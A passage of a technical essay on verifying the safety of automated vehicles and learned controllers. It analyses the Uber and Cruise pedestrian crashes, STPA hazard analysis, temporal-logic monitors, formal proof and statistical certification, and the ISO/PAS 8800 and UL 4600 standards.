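The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 s before the impact and braked 0.7 s after it. The NTSB names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time.

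The investigators also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. Uber had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and about five months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one. NTSB also lists Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

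Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, assuming ideal sensors and varying the pedestrian's speed and direction. In 17 of 20 variations, the system slowed the vehicle enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph.

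When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had made these changes:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in an emergency | 1 s | none |
| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Hard braking when a collision is unavoidable | no | yes |
| Earlier positions after a change of class | discarded | kept |
| Pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk | not a possible goal | a possible goal |
| Volvo's emergency braking | off | on |
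| People in the vehicle | one | two |

Uber also installed cameras that sound a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds. Another developer has since acquired Uber's unit, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

### San Francisco: a second movement after the stop

The Cruise taxi had nobody on board. On the evening of 2 October 2023 it was crossing a junction beside a Nissan with a human driver when a pedestrian, crossing against the signal, paused in the Nissan's lane. Cruise's filing contains an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise had commissioned. Its timeline counts from the moment the taxi touched the pedestrian:

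| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane, when the taxi is 21.5 ft short of the point of contact |
| −0.25 s | The taxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It sets off again, with the pedestrian underneath |
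| 5.8 s | Mismatched wheel rotations trigger another stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest about 20 ft further on |

The experts disagree about the first impact. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided contact entirely by commanding the brakes 0.78 s before impact, but the pedestrian landed in the lane at that moment, leaving no time to detect her. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objects that the danger was visible earlier. At 4.8 s before the taxi's own impact, its predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian showed the two colliding, but the software checked only for conflicts with the taxi's path. The taxi also kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while she crossed in front of it, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

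The second movement is the clearer failure. Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

### Within the limits, with the wrong facts

The second movement would have passed any ordinary speed check, because the taxi reached only 7.7 mph on a street with a 25 mph limit. Its acceleration was probably modest too. The wheels began to slip about two seconds after the taxi set off, and if it had reached its top speed by then, its average acceleration was about 1.7 m/s². A limiter that checked only commanded speed and acceleration would have allowed the movement.

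Pulling over was itself a safety rule. Developers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle should reach after a fault or a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this need only be a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the state with the lowest possible risk. Cruise's software was supposed to have the taxi make an emergency stop and stay there after a severe collision, but move to the outermost lane and stop out of traffic after a milder one.

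The software chose the milder response because it had recorded a side impact, although the taxi had hit the pedestrian with its front. It located an impact using the object's tracked position just before contact. The pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the taxi that its lidar (laser distance sensors) could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore calculated that she was beside the taxi.

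The taxi had already stopped in the outermost lane, so even the milder response required no further movement. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the location as a place to stop. If either this error or the first had not occurred, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was.

Changing classifications did not cause the second movement. After a collision, the software treated every non-vehicle object as a possible person, so it did not have to recognise her as a pedestrian to respond with full caution. This default is much safer than Uber's treatment of "other" objects, but it did not help when the error was about position.

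A property about the pedestrian could have failed for the same reason. In temporal logic, the natural requirement is

G(a person is under the car implies v = 0)

The taxi violated this requirement, but a monitor that took the pedestrian's position from the same software would have reported no violation, because the software did not place the pedestrian under the car. As with the blocked pitot tube, the check is unreliable when the measurement it receives is wrong.

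A safer rule depends on a fact that is easier to establish:

G(a collision occurs implies v = 0 until a person releases the car)

The software had correctly detected a collision, so under this rule the taxi would have stayed still regardless of where the pedestrian was or what the map contained. Koopman similarly recommends a brief wait for remote assistance. Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi had set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

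A car that waits in a traffic lane blocks other vehicles, and one of them might hit it. Koopman notes that stranded robotaxis had already drawn heavy criticism in San Francisco, which may have encouraged the design. A wait of a few seconds after every detected collision would add little to that problem. Longer waits are harder to justify after a scraped bumper than after an impact that may have injured someone.

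A simple check eventually ended the dragging. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a fault and ordered a stop. The check needed no information about people, but it took four seconds to respond. Without the check, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet.

### What Cruise changed

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to a summary by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the defect could make a car pull over when it should have stayed in place, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the taxi stationary on 2 October.

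Cruise's handling of the crash did the company further damage. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one of the department's stated reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. A law firm hired by Cruise found no proof of intentional deception but blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

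### Changing the number or changing the fact

The two failures differ in how much a different limit would have helped. In Tempe, braking at once under the new jerk limit would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 23 mph, even with the same late recognition. In San Francisco, with a speed cap of 4 mph instead of 25, the taxi would still have dragged the pedestrian, but more slowly. Only a cap of zero would have prevented the dragging, and the software would have had to determine when to apply it.

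A limit that blocks an emergency action needs a higher value or an exception, as UN Regulation 171 provides for steering in some bends. An exception brings back the false alarms that the limit was meant to contain, so engineers have to measure how often it would apply needlessly. If the system misreads the situation, it needs better sensing or a rule that remains safe when the sensing is wrong. Cruise's engineers would have had to consider beforehand, in a hazard analysis, what happens if the car pulls over with someone underneath, because no test of the speed limit would have revealed that danger.

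## From hazards to a list of properties

A hazard analysis starts from the harm engineers want to prevent and works backwards to the commands that could cause it. One common method is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Bowers and Thomas applied to the XQ-58A before neural networks flew it. STPA suits learned components because the analyst asks only what a controller might command and in which situation, not how it chooses the command.

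The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the method. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, draws a diagram of the controllers and what they control, lists the unsafe control actions, and looks for the causes of each. A control action, which is a command such as "steer left", is unsafe if it leads to a hazard in a particular context and under the worst conditions.

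### The car leaves its lane

Suppose the loss is a crash, the hazard is that the car leaves its lane, and the controller is a system that keeps the car centred. A steering command can be missing, wrong, mistimed, or of the wrong duration. Inverting each unsafe action gives a property:

| Unsafe steering command | Context that makes it unsafe | Resulting property |
|---|---|---|
| Missing: no correction | The car is drifting towards a lane line | Within 0.3 m of a line, the system steers away from it |
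| Wrong: a hard turn | The car is already on its path | The system adds at most 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration |
| Mistimed: steering starts late | A bend begins | The system steers into the bend within 0.8 s |
| Too long: a correction continues | The car is back at the lane centre | The correction ends within 0.5 s |

STPA supplies the form of these properties but not the numbers. The Handbook's example constraints for aircraft brakes contain "TBD seconds". The 0.8 s in the table comes from physics. Suppose a car with 0.95 m of room on each side enters a bend of 600 m radius at 30 m/s, so that the lane curves away from it at 1.5 m/s². If the system does nothing for T seconds, the car drifts 0.75T² metres. If it then steers at the limit of 3 m/s², the car drifts another 0.75T² metres before it stops moving outwards. The total of 1.5T² stays below 0.95 m if T is less than 0.8 s. The 0.3 m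 and the 0.5 s are only illustrations.

openpilot's steering limits cover only the second row. A controller that always outputs zero satisfies that row and violates the first and third, so an engineer who had filled in this table would have noticed the gap before choosing a limiter.

In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) carried out a full analysis of this kind for the US road safety regulator. They treated lane departure as two hazards, one from too little steering and one from too much. They described the context of a steering command with two variables, whether the command points towards the intended path and what other vehicle systems are requesting. These give eight contexts. They checked each for nine ways the command could be unsafe, then condensed the 72 results into 11 unsafe control actions. Across the whole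 system they identified 48 unsafe control actions with 1,005 possible causes, and wrote 73 safety requirements in response.

Becker and colleagues' risk ratings help explain why limiters are mainly designed to prevent sudden swerves. ISO 26262 grades hazards from A to D, with D the most demanding. They rate too much steering D at every level of automation, but too little steering only B if an attentive driver supervises and D if the driver is not paying attention. They also note that a torque limit, which lets the driver override the system, may stop the system from following a tight bend.

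The Handbook requires the context to describe the true state of the world, not the controller's belief about it. "The system brakes during take-off" is a correctly stated unsafe action. "The system brakes because it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" mixes the action with its cause, which belongs in the last step. This matters for run-time monitors, which can check only the measured state, as the Cruise crash showed.

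### A gap of less than two seconds

Some limits need no context. *FixDrive* (2025), which repairs the behaviour of simulated vehicles, gives the example G(speed < 60), which depends only on speed. The rule "Do not accelerate when the gap is under two seconds" is almost as simple to state, but it forbids some safe actions and allows some unsafe ones.

Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, applied STPA to openpilot. They describe the context by the headway time (the gap divided by the car's own speed) and by the difference in speed from the car ahead. They put the safe headway at roughly 2 to 3 s and rate acceleration as follows:

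| Headway | Own speed compared with the car ahead | Accelerating | Not accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Same or slower | no hazard | no hazard |
| Short | Faster | hazard: too close | no hazard |
| Long | Same or slower | no hazard | hazard: needless stop |
| Long | Faster | hazard: too close | no hazard |

The two-second rule is too strict in the first row and too lax in the last. In the first row, a car at 25 m/s is 40 m behind another, a headway of 1.6 s, but the car ahead is doing 30 m/s, so the gap is growing and gentle acceleration does no harm. In the last row, a car at 30 m/s is 75 m behind a lorry doing 15 m/s. The headway is 2.5 s, yet they will collide in five seconds unless the car brakes.

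Rubaiyat and colleagues' table has its own problems if read literally as a specification. It forbids acceleration whenever the car is faster than the one ahead, even if that car is 500 m away. It also calls for acceleration whenever the road ahead is clear enough, even if the car is already at the speed the driver has set. The table omits this set speed and each car's stopping distance. The condition that Prebet and colleagues proved for following another car compares stopping distances. With the braking figures from that example, it allows gentle acceleration where the car has a gap of 40 m and needs about 37 m, but forbids it behind the lorry, where the car needs 106 m even without accelerating.

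The contexts are also useful for testing. Rubaiyat and colleagues fed openpilot false sensor data when the simulated car was in one of the hazardous contexts, and this produced a wider range of hazards than injecting faults at random times did.

### From 88 requirements to 20 properties

Requirements written in plain language lose some of their content when they are turned into properties a verifier can check. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (Brat, Bushnell and colleagues, 2015) describes this process for NASA's simulation of a twin-engine airliner. The flight control software had no learned component, which should have made the task easier. The team started with 88 requirements for guidance, navigation and control, based on US aviation regulations, and used Boeing 737 training material to turn them into 20 properties of the guidance system.

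The simulation had no detailed navigation model, and the team left stability to established mathematical methods, so the drop does not mean that the other 68 were impossible to formalise. Of the 20, three could not be formalised because they concerned parts that the simulation did not contain, such as the wing spoilers. Twelve depended on assumptions about the aircraft's physics that experts confirmed but nobody proved.

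One requirement was that the guidance be "capable of climbing at a defined rate", limited by engine performance and airspeed. The verifier had no model of how the aircraft moves, so the team instead required each pitch command to be higher than the one before whenever the aircraft's flight path is less steep than commanded. A controller that raised the command by a millionth of a degree each time would satisfy this condition and hardly climb. The condition also omits the limits on engine performance and airspeed, so a controller that kept raising the nose until the aircraft stalled would satisfy it too.

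The translation still exposed faults. In the simulation, the pilot's manual inputs did not override the autopilot on all three axes, and two requirements about which control mode should engage contradicted each other. The work took about three person-months, including only 0.2 person-months to run the verifier. Most of the rest went into preparing the models and tools, writing the properties and working out the physical assumptions.

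A recent count of this kind for a learned component is hard to find. The closest counterpart is *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a 2025 review by Fink, Adiego and colleagues. They describe a process in which a safety engineer writes a requirement, a control engineer turns it into a concrete limit, such as a temperature that must never exceed 60 °C, and a specialist in formal methods writes the formula. These steps often have to be repeated several times because people from different fields use the same words differently. Fink and colleagues do not report how many requirements make it through this process.

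Language models can now do part of this work. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a model drafts the formula, and an automatic type check returns any errors for repair. This kind of check catches malformed formulas but misses a well-formed formula with the wrong number, such as the mistranslated recharge threshold for the flight recorder's battery.

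### The completeness argument

An engineer who has a list of proved properties may want to conclude that the system is safe. The argument runs:

1. The analysis has identified every hazard.
2. A property covers each hazard.
3. Each property holds.
4. Therefore the system is safe.

If "safe" means that no hazard occurs, the conclusion follows from the premises. All three premises are hard to establish.

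The Handbook calls its four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". This is true, because a command is either given or not given, and if it is given, only its content, timing or duration can be wrong. But the proof does not cover the list of hazards, the diagram of controllers or the contexts. For example, Becker and colleagues' context variables for steering include neither speed nor road surface. Adding four speed ranges and three surfaces would turn their 72 cases into 864 and would still leave out wind, road markings and the driver's state.

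Two methods applied to the same system can also give different lists. Becker and colleagues used both STPA and an older method in which the analyst considers how each function might fail. With the older method they identified 153 malfunctions, a list they say is not exhaustive and depends on the analyst's judgement. STPA revealed a hazard that the older method had missed, in which neither the driver nor the system is steering. The team later merged this hazard with another, a badly coordinated handover.

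Some hazards involve no malfunction. A camera, a processor and a steering motor can all work as designed while low sun makes a network misjudge the lane, as happened in the CARLA study. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (2022), addresses such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards caused by an inadequate specification or inadequate performance, and it names machine learning as an area where this matters. It also covers misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. It leaves electronic faults to ISO 26262 and excludes cyberattacks, so following this standard alone does not cover every hazard either.

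ISO 21448 does not assume the first premise. It has separate chapters for known and unknown scenarios, and calls for the manufacturer to estimate the remaining risk from hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of. The manufacturer cannot write a property for such a scenario, so the evidence has to come from broad testing and from observing vehicles after release.

The second premise fails when a property covers only part of its hazard, as with the climb requirement. It also fails if the list contains only properties of commands. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) points out that a correct command can still end in a hazard if the actuator does not carry it out or the plant responds unexpectedly. For example, a correct steering command may not turn a car on ice. Another gap is that neither STPA nor a conventional risk assessment models how a hazard develops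 into a loss. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) found this gap for emergency evasive manoeuvres, so they added a state machine, a diagram of the situations a vehicle can be in and the transitions between them.

For the third premise, a "proved" result may mean very little. Suppose a property requires a correction whenever the car's distance from the lane centre exceeds 150. Its author meant centimetres, but the software measures in metres. The car is never 150 m from the centre, so the property holds whatever the component does. *Containment Verification* (2026), a study of safeguards for AI software, recommends testing whether the situation each property describes can occur.

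Small doubts about individual requirements also add up. If engineers were 99% confident that each of Becker and colleagues' 73 requirements held, and the doubts were independent, they would be only 48% confident that all of them did.

### Proof against an explicit world model

Some researchers think these difficulties call for greater use of formal methods. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches that combine a verifier, a safety specification and a model of how the system affects its surroundings, called a world model, to produce a quantitative guarantee, which may be a probability. The closed-loop proofs for cars and aircraft are small examples, with the plant's equations as the world model.

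Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model needs to include only the details that matter for the specification, not the whole world. Where those details are uncertain, the model can allow for more than will really happen. For example, Daggitt and colleagues' proof about a car in a crosswind assumes nothing about the wind except that the wind term changes by at most 1 per step.

Critics reply that the proof has only moved the risk into its assumption about wind. If the wind term changes by 1.5 in one step, the bound on the car's position grows from 3 to 3.5 units. The next reading may then fall outside the range covered by the proof, so the guarantee no longer holds. Engineers could assume stronger wind from the start, but they would then need a wider road or a more accurate network and sensor. A road test would rely on the same assumption without stating it, whereas the proof makes it explicit,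 so engineers can compare it with measured wind.

Perception is a harder problem for this approach than wind. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research aim but describes world models with formal guarantees as still "challenging to construct". It notes that a physicist can usually write down a rocket steering algorithm she has discovered, but not the algorithm by which she recognises her mother. Progress up to 2026 fits this contrast. Researchers have proved several controllers safe for unlimited time when the inputs are positions and speeds, but when the input is a camera image, the proofs depend on a learned model of what the camera would see.

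Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, consider an absolute guarantee infeasible in practice because the surroundings are too uncertain. They add that specifications for learned components are also hard to derive. Their view is convincing for a whole car in city traffic, but too strong for a narrow property such as the one Teuber and colleagues proved for two collision avoidance networks, provided the proof's assumptions hold.

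### Statistical bounds

Bensalem and colleagues propose a weaker kind of guarantee:

P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, an engineer could be 99% confident that the component is wrong at most once in a thousand cases. To reach a useful ε, Bensalem and colleagues add a monitor that compares each new input with recorded ones and accepts the network's decision only if it resembles decisions known to be correct. A monitor that rejected everything would make the network safe but useless, so the rejection rate matters as much as the error rate. They leave to future work the final step of combining the monitor's guarantees into one figure for the component.

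In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) turn the idea into a certification procedure. A public authority sets an acceptable failure rate and the inputs it applies to. The developer then samples the system's behaviour and calculates an upper limit on its true failure rate. The system passes if this limit is no higher than the acceptable rate. The tester needs no access to the network's parameters and can repeat the test after every retraining.

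The authority can divide the acceptable rate among known problems according to how often they occur. If a camera meets glare during 2% of its driving time and fails at a rate of 10⁻⁸ in glare, glare contributes 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the total. Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an emergency braking system and a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the figure used in aviation for the most critical functions. They have not applied it to a deployed system.

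So low a rate is very hard to establish by sampling. Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl use, requires

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

samples to bound a rate to within t with confidence 1 − α. For t = 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, that is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, or about 73,000 years of testing at a million images a second. If the network makes no mistakes at all during the test, a simpler calculation needs only 4.6 billion images, which would take 77 minutes at that speed. However, both figures are for a rate per image, while the limit is per hour. A camera that delivers 20 images a second produces 72,000 an hour, so if one wrong image counts as a failure, the rate per image has to be 72,000 times lower.

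Levy and Perl's method avoids such numbers for a single image by assuming a distribution. It disturbs the image at random many times and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. If these values follow a normal distribution, their average and standard deviation are enough to calculate how often they would cross the failure threshold. For example, if the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.05, a threshold of 0.5 is six standard deviations above the average, and the probability of crossing it is about 10⁻⁹.

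A thousand samples can produce this figure even if none comes near the threshold. If one disturbance in a million caused a failure, a thousand samples would miss it 99.9% of the time. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method can miss narrow failures, that some networks' outputs are not normally distributed, and that the certificate does not cover inputs outside the agreed domain. They also report that on the small ACAS Xu networks the estimates came within 1% of exact results. If this means percentage points, that accuracy is far too coarse to confirm a rate of 10⁻⁹.

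Their case against formal proof is partly out of date. They regard proof as impractical for networks of more than a few thousand neurons, but Fink and colleagues say verifiers can now handle tens of thousands of ReLUs. A verifier can also find narrow failures that sampling misses.

Proof and sampling can support each other. The crosswind proof assumes that the sensor error never exceeds 0.25, and a statistical test can estimate how often it does. If the error exceeded 0.25 once in a million readings, and the sensor took 20 readings a second, the proof's assumption would fail about once every 14 hours of driving. An engineer could use that estimate to decide whether to improve the sensor or prove the property for a larger error. Supporters of both methods also agree that engineers should not choose the acceptable risk alone. Levy and Perl leave the choice to a public authority, and Dalrymple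 and colleagues want society to make it collectively.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

ISO/PAS 8800 is a recent specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. According to Fink and colleagues, it and two related documents recommend formal verification for high-risk systems, along with translating safety requirements into formulas step by step. Because this is a recommendation, a manufacturer can also rely on other evidence.

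UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. It does not prescribe a design or set a pass mark for road tests. A developer could include the completeness argument in a safety case, but would have to support each premise, including the claim that the hazard analysis was thorough enough. The standard also calls for developers to collect data after release that could prove the argument wrong.
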